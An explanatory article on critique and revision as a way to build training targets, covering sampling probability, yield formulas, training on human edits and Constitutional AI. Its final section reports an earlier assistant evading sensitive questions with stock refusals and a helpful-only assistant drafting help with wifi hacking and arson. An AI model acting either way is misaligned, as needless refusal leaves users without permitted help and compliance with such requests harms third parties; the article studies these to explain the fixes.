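# Critique and revision as a way to make training targets a model would not produce on its own

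## Why some training targets have to be constructed

Critique and revision is a way to make training data for language models. A model answers a prompt, a person or a model (often the same one) points out what is wrong with the answer and rewrites it, and developers then train a model to give the rewritten answer directly. Developers use this method when the model would almost never write the answer they want on its own, so filtering its outputs would yield very few good examples.

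The starting model is the model about to be trained. It may be a base model, which is a pretrained language model with no instruction or preference training, or a model that a developer has already tuned.

### The probability of an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, and the software draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. This product shrinks quickly as answers get longer. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about one in 38,000, even though every token was the most likely choice. To compare answers of different lengths, researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the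 exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. The perplexity in this example is 1.11, and the lowest possible value is 1.

Developers rarely need one exact string, because most questions have many acceptable answers. The useful number is the combined probability of those answers, p, which is the chance that a single sampled answer is acceptable.

A model can be unlikely to produce even ordinary behaviour on its own. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. The base model could write those two sentences too, but it is far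 more likely to write something else.

### What each kind of training needs

Supervised fine-tuning takes a prompt and a target, the answer that the starting model should learn to give to the bare prompt. It adjusts the model's weights to minimise the target's negative log-probability, a sum with one term per token, so that each token becomes more probable after the ones before it. The model doesn't need to be able to produce the target itself. Even an answer with a probability of one in a billion gives a usable signal at every token, but somebody has to supply that answer.

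Reinforcement learning does not need a supplied answer. The model samples answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and the update raises the probability of answers that scored well. Often the scorer is a verifier, meaning a test, program or judge that accepts or rejects a finished answer. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that with rewards of 0 and 1, the gradient estimate of the basic algorithm, REINFORCE, is zero unless the batch contains a correct response. GRPO, a widely used successor, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group, so a group in which every answer fails produces no update either. Such groups are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics set, and it produced a correct answer for fewer than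 half of the problems.

Best-of-n selection also works only if the model produces at least one acceptable answer among the n it draws. The method keeps the answer with the highest score, which developers can use directly or as a target for fine-tuning. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) proves that adequate coverage (roughly, enough probability on good answers) is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed.

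Both methods are on-policy when the text comes from the model in training; text from anywhere else is off-policy.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the dependence on sampling. They chose a line from a film as the target and rewarded models only when an answer contained it. Qwen2-7B produced the line in 3.52% of samples before reinforcement learning and in 99.9% afterwards. Two smaller models that began at 0.48% and 0.31% ended at 10.0% and 0.71%. Qwen3-8B produced the line in 0.00% of 10,000 samples before reinforcement learning and remained at 0.00% after it. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on a mixture in which one example in five was the film line. This raised the rate to 42.8%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 100%.

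The same experiments show that reinforcement learning can teach rare behaviour. When Clay and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one for closeness to the film line, the model that had begun at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, another model rose from 3.92% to 92.2% with credit for five intermediate steps, but only to 10.2% with a reward for the final answer alone. So the obstacle is the sparse reward. But the richer rewards required the exact line in one case and the key steps of a known solution in the other. A developer who has that much information can often use it to write a target.

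Even if a model produces a good answer fairly often at first, training may make that answer rare. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the base model needs at most six attempts on average to produce an optimal answer, but REINFORCE makes that answer exponentially rare for a long stretch of training while the average reward goes up.

### Improbable is not impossible

Even if an answer appears in 0.00% of 10,000 samples, the model could still write it. The softmax function, which turns a model's internal scores into probabilities, gives every token a positive value. Every finite answer that the generation rules permit therefore has a positive probability, as *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out. A probability is exactly zero only when those rules exclude a token, for instance when the sampling software discards all but the most likely tokens at each step.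 Yet many correct answers have so little probability that Wu and colleagues call them "effectively invisible under finite sampling".

If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, a success takes 1/p samples on average, and the chance of at least one success in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, a success takes 1,000 samples on average, and a developer who draws 1,000 still has a 37% chance of finding none. If p is one in a million, getting one good answer for each of 10,000 prompts would take about ten billion samples. Repeated failure also doesn't prove that success is impossible. Wu and colleagues calculate that after 8,192 samples without a success, one can say with 95% confidence only that p is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700.

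A model's probable region is the set of answers it produces in a practical number of samples, not every answer with non-zero probability. The region has no sharp edge, and drawing more samples widens it.

An average success rate can hide prompts that the model almost never answers correctly. If one prompt has a success probability p of 0.5 and another has 0.0001, the average success rate is 25%, but the average number of samples needed for a success is 5,001, nearly all of it due to the second prompt. Huang and colleagues define their measure of coverage as the average of 1/p over prompts because this is the expected number of generations needed to see an optimal answer.

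### From draft to target

Critique and revision splits the work into steps to produce a response the model would be unlikely to give directly. Suppose a prompt asks for a note declining a dinner invitation without giving a reason. The model first writes a draft that thanks the host and blames a deadline at work. The critique is that the draft gives a reason. The reviser, a person or a model, sees the draft and usually the critique, then writes a revision that keeps the thanks and drops the deadline. A verifier may check the revision. Developers then fine-tune the starting model on the original request paired with the revised note.

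They leave the draft and the critique out of that training pair. If both stayed in, the model would learn to repair a faulty note it was given, which is a different skill from writing a good one on the first attempt.

The model that drafts and revises need not be the starting model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the best-known use of the method, had an assistant already trained for helpfulness draft and revise answers, then fine-tuned a pretrained language model on the results. This matters for any claim that revised answers stay close to what a model would have written, because a draft is likely under the model that wrote it but may be much less likely under a different starting model.

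Writing an answer from scratch also produces a target, however small p is, but that answer may not resemble the model's own wording, while a revision can keep every sound part of the draft. Context distillation, which samples from the model under a helpful prompt that developers later remove, provides the extra information before the model begins to write. Revision applies that information to a finished attempt with particular faults.

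### How revision changes the odds

For a given prompt, let π(d) be the probability of a draft d, and let R(y | d) be the probability that the reviser turns d into the answer y. The critique and anything else the reviser has in view are part of R. Many different drafts can lead to the same revised answer, so its probability is a sum over all of them:

ρ(y) = Σ π(d) × R(y | d), summed over every draft d.

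Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the distribution this way in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill*, where a model repairs its own failed answers. The sum shows that revision can produce answers that sampling does not, because two fairly likely steps can replace one very unlikely one. Suppose that 40% of drafts share a certain fault, and that the reviser turns half of those into a particular acceptable answer y. Then y has a probability of at least 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 among revised answers, even if the drafting model would give it directly only once in a million attempts.

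If a verifier discards the failures, the surviving targets follow ρ restricted to acceptable answers and rescaled to sum to one. Sampling from the drafting model and filtering would instead keep that model's relative probabilities among acceptable answers. If the model were three times as likely to produce one good phrasing as another, the targets would keep that ratio. Revision replaces these relative probabilities with those in ρ. Zhang and colleagues accept this as a bias of their method and offer no mathematical bound on it, since a reviser told to edit lightly can still rewrite everything.

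The yield follows from considering the two ways in which a draft can end as a usable target. Let Z be the chance that a draft is already acceptable, and assume that the procedure keeps such drafts unchanged. This route contributes Z. With probability 1 − Z the draft fails, and the reviser then repairs it with probability r, which contributes (1 − Z)r. The two cases exclude each other, so the acceptance rate per draft is

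S = Z + (1 − Z)r.

Suppose Z = 0.001 and r = 0.56. Without revision, getting a usable target takes 1/Z = 1,000 samples on average. With revision, S = 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.56 ≈ 0.56, so it takes 1/S, or about 1.8 drafts. Each failed draft also needs one more generation for its revision, for a total of about 3.6 generations, or 5.3 if a model writes the critique as a separate text. Either way, revision reduces the number of generations more than a hundredfold. S barely depends on Z. If Z were zero, sampling would never produce a target, but revision would still produce one from 56% of drafts.

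The formula assumes that something can tell good drafts from bad ones, so that only the bad ones are revised. If the reviser rewrites every draft, the first term becomes Zk, where k is the chance that a good draft is still good after rewriting. This hardly matters when Z is 0.001, but at Z = 0.9, k = 0.8 and r = 0.56, revision lowers the yield from 90% to about 78%. Without a verifier at the end, an r of 0.56 also means that about 44% of the training targets in the low-Z example still contain the fault the developer set out to remove. A verifier can filter out these faulty targets, but any it wrongly accepts go into the training data as correct answers.

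The number of drafts needed for a usable target now depends mainly on r, which depends mostly on what the reviser knows. A fault that anyone can see once they look for it, such as the excuse in the dinner note, is easy to repair by stating the rule plainly. A wrong answer that comes from missing knowledge is harder to repair, because the same model with the same information may well repeat the mistake. The values in the example are close to ones that Zhang and colleagues measured for a small model reading clock faces (Z = 0.0003, r = 0.57), but that model was given an expert's response and an instruction that included the correct time. When the correct time was removed from the instruction, r fell to 0.006. With that value of r, a usable target in the example takes 143 drafts instead of 1.8.

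## Human editing of model outputs

A human editor can correct a draft using knowledge the model lacks. *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) gives an example from a service that turns recorded medical consultations into notes. A doctor asks whether the patient has had any more chest pain, and the patient answers "Not really. No." The model summarizes this as "chest pain", and the person checking the note changes it to "Denies chest pain."

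In this service, doctors and scribes correct drafts on a dashboard as part of their normal work, with no instructions about what to change. Other projects hire annotators and give them guidelines or someone else's critique.

The record of an edit is normally the prompt, the draft and the final text. The dashboard logged no keystrokes, so Yao and colleagues had to work out afterwards which words the editor had changed, and they didn't know why she had changed them. An editor may change a phrase because it is false or because she prefers another wording. They point out that corrections of errors suit general training, while changes made for taste suit a model for that one user.

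*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to train on a model's draft and the user's edited version. Developers can use the edited version as a target for supervised fine-tuning, pair it with the draft and train the model to prefer the edited version, or count the changes and use reinforcement learning to reduce that number.

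### Training on the words that changed

Fine-tuning on the final text gives every token the same weight, including the many that the editor left unchanged. Yao and colleagues developed SALT (Sequence Alignment (un)Likelihood Training), which also uses the draft. They started with a summariser trained on medical conversations and collected edited notes from ten physicians. The training set contained 1,279 short summaries, each paired with its draft, taken from seventy notes from seven of the physicians.

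The first step is to align the draft with the edited version using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which finds the best match between two sequences and marks each item as kept, inserted, deleted or substituted. For example, if an editor changes "patient takes one aspirin daily" to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin", the words "patient" and "aspirin" match. The editor removed "takes", "one" and "daily" and added "doesn't", "want", "to" and "take".

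SALT then trains the model on both texts. For a token that the editor kept or added, the loss is the usual −log p, where p is the model's probability for that token. For a token that the editor removed, the loss is −log(1 − p), which trains the model to give that token a lower probability. This loss is 2.3 for a removed token with a probability of 0.9 but only 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.1, so the penalty falls mainly on mistakes that the model would probably repeat.

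SALT did slightly better than fine-tuning on the edited text alone. On edited notes outside the training set, ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with the reference text, rose from 57.8 to 58.4, and a similar score for medical concepts rose from 61.0 to 62.1. The SALT model produced about 5% fewer of the words that editors had removed. It also produced about 7% fewer of the words they had added, but 7% more of the medical concepts they had added.

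Yao and colleagues also compared SALT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to raise the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. They used the edited summary as the preferred text and the draft as the rejected one. With GPT-2 (117 million parameters), SALT reached a ROUGE-1 score of 0.394, compared with 0.381 for plain fine-tuning on the edits and 0.379 and 0.372 for two settings of DPO.

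They suggest that DPO did worse because it penalises the whole draft, although most of the draft's words also appear in the edited version. This can only be part of the explanation, because DPO uses the difference between the two texts' log-probabilities, and any shared opening cancels out exactly. But after the first change, the same words follow different contexts and no longer cancel, so DPO can lower the probability of words the editor kept. The comparison covers one very small model and two DPO settings, which is not enough to rank the methods in general.

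### What editing changed in trained dialogue models

Occhipinti, Marchi and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning with HED-IT*, compared models trained on edited text with models trained on the unedited versions. They collected 9,301 Italian dialogues from three sources: film script excerpts, film excerpts rewritten by ChatGPT, and dialogues ChatGPT generated from prompts. Two native speakers trained for the task edited the dialogues. Their instructions were to cut repetition, constant agreement and excessive thanks from ChatGPT's dialogues, and to discard excerpts that would take too much work to edit.

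The annotators accepted 2.4% of the ChatGPT dialogues unchanged, edited 95.4% and discarded 2.2%, so in the yield formula Z was 0.024 and r was about 0.98. For the film excerpts Z was 0.068, but r was only 0.40 because the annotators discarded 56% of them. People had written these excerpts, but many relied on images that a reader cannot see, and an editor who doesn't know what was on the screen can do little to fix them.

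Editing improved the dialogues. Native speakers rated 208 of the ChatGPT dialogues on five-point scales before and after editing. The average rating for how likely the text was to be machine-written fell from 3.30 to 2.88, and the average for understandability rose from 4.05 to 4.18.

Occhipinti and colleagues then fine-tuned Pythia, a family of open models, at 1.4, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. They trained one version of each size on original dialogues and another on the same number of edited dialogues. When the models continued new conversations, raters found the output of those trained on edited text less machine-like at every size, by 0.10, 0.15 and 0.15 points. Editing had made the training text 0.42 points less machine-like, so the improvement in the output was about a quarter to a third as large. Understandability fell slightly for the two smaller models and rose slightly for the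 largest.

Other measurements were mixed. Repetition fell in the two smaller models but rose in the largest, from a score of 1.49 to 1.78. The models trained on edited text also had lower perplexity, but Occhipinti and colleagues tested each model on the kind of text it was trained on, and edited dialogues may be easier to predict. They conclude that editing matters more for small models, but the smallest model gained least in naturalness ratings.

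The design also mixes editing with filtering. Dialogues that the annotators had discarded made up 17% of the original set and had no counterpart in the edited set. Some of the benefit may therefore come from removing bad examples, which takes much less work than rewriting them.

### Learning from users' everyday edits

Users of writing assistants already edit drafts because they need the text. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) presents PRELUDE, a framework for learning from these edits. It measures each draft's edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the user's final version. The aim is to reduce the total edit distance over many requests.

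Gao and colleagues' algorithm, CIPHER, uses edits to adjust the prompt rather than as training targets, so the model's weights don't change. After a substantial edit, it prompts GPT-4 to describe the preference that would explain the change, such as "bullet points, brief", and stores the description with the request. When a new request arrives, CIPHER finds the most similar earlier requests, merges their descriptions into one and adds the result to the prompt. The researchers chose this design because fine-tuning a separate model for every user is expensive and could undo the safety testing of the original model.

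The CIPHER experiments covered 200 requests and used GPT-4 as both the writing model and a simulated user, whose hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with no learning, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A model given the hidden preferences reduced it by 86% and 94%. Learning one general preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than no learning, because a style the user wanted for film reviews was wrong for news articles.

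When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4, their simulated user, to edit drafts directly, it always changed something, even if the draft already met the preference. They therefore had it first decide whether an edit was necessary, a step a person might not need. In a small check with three people, who edited according to a stated preference, 60% of CIPHER's outputs needed no edits, compared with 77% for the model that was given the preference.

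Misra and colleagues used the same tasks in 2026 and did fine-tune the model. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and Qwen 3 32B played the user. The user was either a thorough editor, who applied every hidden preference, or a partial editor, who applied a random selection of them each time. The thorough editor then edited the responses of every trained model, whichever editor had supplied its training data. The figures below give the average edit distance per token of the response, so lower is better.

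| Training method | Summaries, thorough editor's data | Summaries, partial editor's data | Emails, thorough editor's data | Emails, partial editor's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and edited text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

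Fine-tuning on edited summaries cut the editing by over 40% when the editor was thorough, but by almost nothing when the editor was partial. DPO was less sensitive to the quality of the edits, though for summaries, using it on the thorough editor's data was worse than not training at all. Combining the two losses worked far better than either alone for summaries, but was not reliably better for emails. The last row shows results for an algorithm that tries the trained models on live requests and increasingly picks the one whose outputs need the least editing. It was rarely the best method, but it never did very badly.

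Like the SALT results, these show that the draft contains useful information, and a method that uses only the edited text loses this information. However, both the editor and the preferences were artificial. A person's edits are likely to be less consistent than those of a model applying a list of preferences.

Feedback that users type into a chat is a weaker signal than an edit, because a complaint such as "that's not what I meant" indicates a problem without supplying the replacement. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained on the content of such feedback from two large collections of chat logs. This improved performance on the short questions of one benchmark but not on the longer, more complex questions of another.

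### Why small improvements can be enough

Misra and colleagues explain the failure of fine-tuning with partial edits by looking at how far an edit moves the distribution of answers. The edited texts follow the distribution ρ from the previous section, with the user as reviser. Let γ be the smallest probability, over all possible drafts, that the user turns a draft into the best answer. Distance here means total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under an assumption about how users edit, they prove that

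distance(edited texts, ideal) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal).

The assumption is that users change y into y′ more often than y′ into y, exactly in proportion to how much more probable y′ is under the ideal distribution. If γ is 0.2 and the drafts are at a distance of 0.9 from the ideal distribution, the edited texts may still be at 0.72. A model that learns to imitate the edited texts perfectly will be just as far from the ideal. More examples of the same kind reduce the imitation error but don't bring the edited texts any closer to the ideal.

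A learner can do better if it treats the edited text only as an improvement on the draft. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) develops the theory for systems such as search engines. In each round t, the system receives a request x and presents a result y. The user returns a result ȳ that is usually somewhat better but need not be the best possible result, y\*. The system never observes the utility U, which measures the quality of a result.

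The main assumption is that the user closes at least a fixed fraction α of the gap between the system's result and the best one:

U(x, ȳ) − U(x, y) ≥ α [U(x, y\*) − U(x, y)] − ξ.

The slack term ξ, which is never negative, measures how far an edit falls short of this. If a draft is worth 40 points, the best text is worth 100 and α is 0.1, the edit needs to be worth only 46 for ξ to be zero.

The theory also assumes that utility is linear. Each request and result has a vector of known features φ(x, y), with a length of at most R, and utility is the product of these features with an unknown weight vector w\*. The algorithm keeps its own estimate w, presents the result that scores highest under w, and then adds the difference between the edited and the original features:

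w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

Regret is the average gap between the best possible result and the one that the system presented. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ + 2R‖w\*‖ / (α√T).

In the proof, each update adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w because the system always presents its highest-scoring result, so after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T. The inner product of w and w\* equals the sum of all the improvements users have made, and it cannot exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most 2R√T‖w\*‖, which means users cannot keep making large improvements indefinitely. Each improvement is at least a fraction α of the remaining gap, apart from the slack, so the gaps must shrink too.

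If the slack is always zero, regret tends to zero even though nobody shows the system a perfect answer. Smaller improvements slow convergence. The bound depends on α√T, so an editor who closes 10% of the gap may need 25 times as many rounds as one who closes 50%. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general, even if users always return the best result.

The result does not apply directly to language models. The utility of their outputs is not linear in known features, and sampling does not find the highest-scoring text. The guarantee also requires users to correct the system's current outputs, whereas a developer who fine-tunes on a stored log is using edits of an older model's drafts. The theory is still a good reason to train on the difference between draft and edit, which SALT and DPO do in different ways.

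### Human edits in published training pipelines

DeepSeek used human editing to make reasoning readable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company first trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of human reasoning, because it hypothesized that human patterns might limit what the model could discover. The model solved hard problems, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

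For the next model, R1, DeepSeek therefore collected thousands of "cold-start" examples and fine-tuned the base model on them before any reinforcement learning. Human annotators rewrote a small number of reasoning traces in a more natural, conversational style, and a language model then rewrote a larger number in the same style. The drafts from R1-Zero also came from a different model than the one being trained, although both started from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

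It's unclear how much of R1's readability came from these edits. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model, notes that the cold-start data included R1-Zero outputs that people had filtered and corrected, but that its exact composition was unknown. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping to one language. That reward slightly lowered performance, which suggests that the reasoning people prefer to read does not always work best for the model.

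*HelpSteer3* (2025) is an open dataset with contributions from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 regions. Some annotators wrote feedback on how helpful a model's response was, and separate groups edited the response based on the combined feedback. The dataset therefore includes reasons for the edits, which are missing from ordinary user edits.

The HelpSteer3 team used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits responses. Here the draft and the feedback stay in the editing model's input, because the aim is to train a good reviser. When the system is used, a third model answers a prompt, and the two trained models criticise and improve the answer. The team found that generating more first answers, more feedback and more edits improved the results further. A developer could also fine-tune a starting model on the final answers, but the human edits would then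 influence it only indirectly, through the models trained on them.

### How far editors move a text

Editing a model's draft is faster than writing from scratch. In a comparison by Occhipinti and colleagues, the same annotator produced 17 dialogues an hour from scratch and 39 by editing machine-written drafts. Token output rose even more, from 1,695 to 6,627 an hour, partly because the edited dialogues were longer. They reflected the length of the drafts and averaged about 170 tokens, compared with 100 for the dialogues the annotator wrote alone.

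Much of the saving comes from text that the editor leaves alone. In the ChatGPT dialogues, annotators left 52% of the turns unchanged, deleted 19% and edited 29%. In the turns they edited, they made about 36 word edits per 100 words. Yao and colleagues found that clinicians changed only 6.2% of tokens when editing, whereas 45.6% of tokens differed between machine-written summaries and ones that people had written independently.

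These figures do not prove that drafts anchor editors, meaning that editors keep wording they would not have chosen themselves. The two percentages for medical summaries come from different sets of conversations, and two good summaries can share few words. A light edit may also mean that the draft was good. Annotators of the Italian dialogues kept some text by design, because their guidelines called for limited effort.

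Edited dialogues still show traces of machine writing. Editing lowered the ChatGPT dialogues' repetition score from 4.77 to 3.59, but unedited film excerpts scored 2.60. Film dialogue is a different genre, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

Research on machine translation offers a closer comparison, because people can translate the same kind of text with and without a machine draft. In *Post-editese* (2019), Antonio Toral compared the two in three datasets covering five translation directions. Post-edited translations, in which translators had corrected a machine draft, were simpler and more standardised than translations from scratch, and they kept more of the source language's patterns. The machine's influence on the style was still statistically detectable after the corrections.

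Whether anchoring is a problem depends on what the developer wants to change. An editor can remove empty politeness or add a missing "denies" without touching the rest, so the target keeps most of the model's own wording, which perplexity can measure. If the draft's whole approach is wrong, local corrections improve it slightly but leave the approach in place, so it makes more sense to discard the draft and write a new answer. The annotators in effect recognised this when they threw out more than half of the film excerpts.

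Similarity between the draft and the edited version also makes edits easier to learn from word by word. Yao and colleagues tried treating independently written summaries as edits of the model's drafts. Nearly half of the tokens were marked as changed, so they had to process the pairs further to keep training stable. This reduced the share of changed tokens to 19% but lost 21% of the data. When two texts have little in common, aligning them mostly picks out differences in phrasing, and a word's absence from one text is not evidence that it was an error in the other.

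### Errors that editors overlook

When an editor leaves a sentence unchanged, the record doesn't show whether she checked it or just read past it. The clinicians changed about 6% of the tokens, but the other 94% were not necessarily right. False statements are easier to miss in fluent drafts, because a well-formed sentence gives the editor no reason to stop. Editors who are paid by volume, or who need to finish a note before the next patient, also save time by leaving faults in place.

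It is unknown how often editors missed such errors in these datasets. To measure this, researchers would have to plant errors in drafts and count how many survive editing, or have a second expert check the edited text against the original conversation. Yao et al. and Occhipinti et al. instead measured the quality of the texts and of the trained models. If both the editor and the rater miss a false statement, a rating of how natural the dialogue sounds will not reflect it.

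The partial editor in the experiments by Misra and colleagues left faults in nearly every summary, and fine-tuning on the edited summaries barely helped. But the editor chose at random which preferences to apply, so every kind of fault was corrected in some examples. A real editor who never notices a certain kind of fault leaves no example of its correction in the data.

Fine-tuning on the final text makes a fault that the editor left in more likely, because the fault is part of the target. SALT raises its likelihood twice, because the faulty words count as kept in both the draft and the edited version. With DPO, the fault appears in both the preferred and the rejected text, so its effect largely cancels out. The fault has no effect on the coactive update, because features that are the same before and after the edit drop out of the difference.

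Faults that an editor overlooks raise the regret bound. Suppose she returns a draft unchanged although a better text would be worth g more. The improvement is zero, so the slack ξ must be at least αg, and dividing by α adds at least g to the bound on total regret. If she overlooks such a fault in every draft, the bound on average regret never falls below g, however many drafts she edits. It can fall below g only if a reader or a test catches the fault.

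## Self-critique and revision in Constitutional AI

Having people correct hundreds of thousands of answers is slow and expensive. In December 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic described Constitutional AI, a method that uses a language model to make the corrections. People supplied only a short list of written principles, which the researchers called a constitution, and a few worked examples.

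Bai and colleagues wanted to fix an earlier Anthropic assistant's habit of evading sensitive questions, often with a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". Anthropic had trained that assistant on human judgements of both helpfulness and harmlessness, and Bai and colleagues attributed the habit to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful requests. They wanted the new assistant to engage with such requests and explain why it objected to them.

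Critique and revision make up the first, supervised phase of Constitutional AI. In the second phase, which uses reinforcement learning, a model rather than a person judges which of two answers is less harmful.

### From a harmful draft to a target

The drafts came from a helpful-only assistant. Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement learning only on human judgements of helpfulness, so it tended to do whatever the user wanted.

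In Bai and colleagues' example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant agrees and recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. The researchers' software then adds a fixed request to identify ways in which this answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The same model writes a critique saying that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second fixed request tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. In the revision, the assistant calls the hacking an invasion of privacy, advises strongly against it and mentions possible legal trouble. The software then attaches the revision to the user's original question and drops the first answer, the critique and both requests.

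The question and revised answer have the same format as the original question and answer, so the model can repeat the critique and revision. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds, each starting from the latest revision.

Each round used one of 16 principles, drawn at random. A principle in this phase is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. Many of the principles cover harm in general and have nearly the same meaning. Others are narrower and concern gender bias, help with crimes, suitability for young children, or whether the answer sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. Bai and colleagues said they chose the principles ad hoc for research purposes.

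In the notation used earlier, the reviser's R(y | d) is now an average over the 16 principles, and each round applies it to the output of the one before:

ρₙ(y) = Σ ρₙ₋₁(d) × (1/16) Σₖ Rₖ(y | d),

where ρ₀ is the distribution of first drafts and Rₖ is the reviser working under principle k. Any one principle has a chance of 1 − (15/16)⁴, or about 23%, of coming up at least once in four rounds. If only one principle covers a particular fault, most drafts with that fault will go through all four rounds without meeting it. The overlap between the general principles makes this less of a problem for obvious harms.

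### Why the reviser needed worked examples

The model sometimes wrote a critique when it was supposed to write a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting, which means placing finished examples in the model's input before the new case. The examples all had the same format, so the model could continue the pattern.

There were five examples. In the first, a user wants to burn down his house for the insurance money, and the draft gives instructions. Another concerns sexual consent. In two others, one about setting fire to a boss's car and one about welfare recipients, the draft is already good, so the critique is positive and the revision repeats the draft word for word. The last, about the orbit of Mercury, deals with overconfident claims rather than harm.

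These examples probably taught the model more than the format. Two of them leave the draft unchanged, which shows the model that it may leave a good answer alone, something the principles hardly suggest. The examples also contain a mistake. The critique of the insurance answer says that arson "should be condoned", where the writer obviously meant "condemned", but the revision below it is sound.

### The training data

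Bai and colleagues started from 182,831 red-team prompts, which are meant to bait a model into saying something harmful. People wrote 42,496 of them, and a pretrained model generated the other 140,335 after being shown examples. Four critique-revision pairs per prompt gave about 731,000 revisions.

The training set also included 135,296 prompts from people who wanted ordinary help, each with two unrevised answers from the helpful-only assistant. These roughly 271,000 answers made up about 27% of the responses in the set.

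The helpfulness data were necessary because the starting model was a pretrained language model that had not been trained as an assistant. If it had been trained only on revisions, every example would have been a reply to an objectionable request, and the model could have learned to object to everything. The helpfulness data taught it to answer ordinary requests. An assistant trained on human feedback about helpfulness wrote these answers, so Constitutional AI still relied indirectly on human judgement and removed human labels only for harm.

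The model generated all of this text at temperature 1, which means the software drew each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Training was a single pass through the data, in batches of 1,024 sequences, with a constant learning rate half that of pretraining.

In their overview, Bai and colleagues write that they fine-tuned on the final revisions, but in their description of the method they specify revisions from all four rounds. The targets therefore followed an equal mixture of ρ₁, ρ₂, ρ₃ and ρ₄, and each red-team prompt appeared with four successive revisions of one draft. They describe no verifier to discard failed revisions, so if the reviser left harmful advice in place in the first round and removed it in the second, both versions became targets.

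### How the revisions scored

Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models. Developers train a preference model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one, and the model can then score any answer. One of their models learned from comparisons of harmlessness, another from comparisons of helpfulness, and a third from both.

On red-team prompts, the harmlessness score and the combined score rose with every revision, while the helpfulness score fell. The fall is partly due to the choice of prompts. When a user asks how to hack a neighbour's wifi, the most helpful answer in the narrow sense explains how to do it, so a revision that removes the harmful content is also less helpful. The fall doesn't show that revision would make answers to ordinary questions worse.

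The steady rise in harmlessness scores calls for some caution too. Bai and colleagues warn that preference-model scores are less well calibrated at high values, where the later revisions fall. The scores also rest on comparisons collected when crowdworkers favoured evasive replies, so a revision might have scored higher just by saying less. However, the researchers read samples and found that revisions were rarely evasive.

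Their reading also showed that the first revision usually removed most of the harm and that later revisions made small changes. In one example, the question is how to steal from a grocery store. The draft gives tips, and the first revision replaces them with advice against stealing and a suggestion to try food banks. The second critique calls this answer perfect, and the second revision changes only a few words. The third critique says that the answer should point out that theft is illegal, although it already does. The fourth round uses the principle about young children, and its critique says that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, although nothing in the question suggests that a child asked it. The last revision therefore says that stealing is wrong and no longer mentions the law.

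Because the principles are drawn at random, a later revision can undo an earlier one, and an extra round may change an answer without improving it. A larger set of principles didn't raise the harmlessness score either. Bai and colleagues expected it to make the revisions more varied, which would help the later reinforcement learning, but they did not measure variety.

### What the critiques contributed

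Writing a critique first requires an extra generation in every round, so Bai and colleagues tried going straight from draft to revision. For small models, revisions written after a critique scored better on harmlessness. For large models, the two kinds scored about the same, with the critiqued revisions very slightly ahead.

The largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, wrote critiques that were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The first critique in the grocery example correctly objects to the advice on theft, then adds that taking cheap items such as sweets and gum can harm lower-income communities. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

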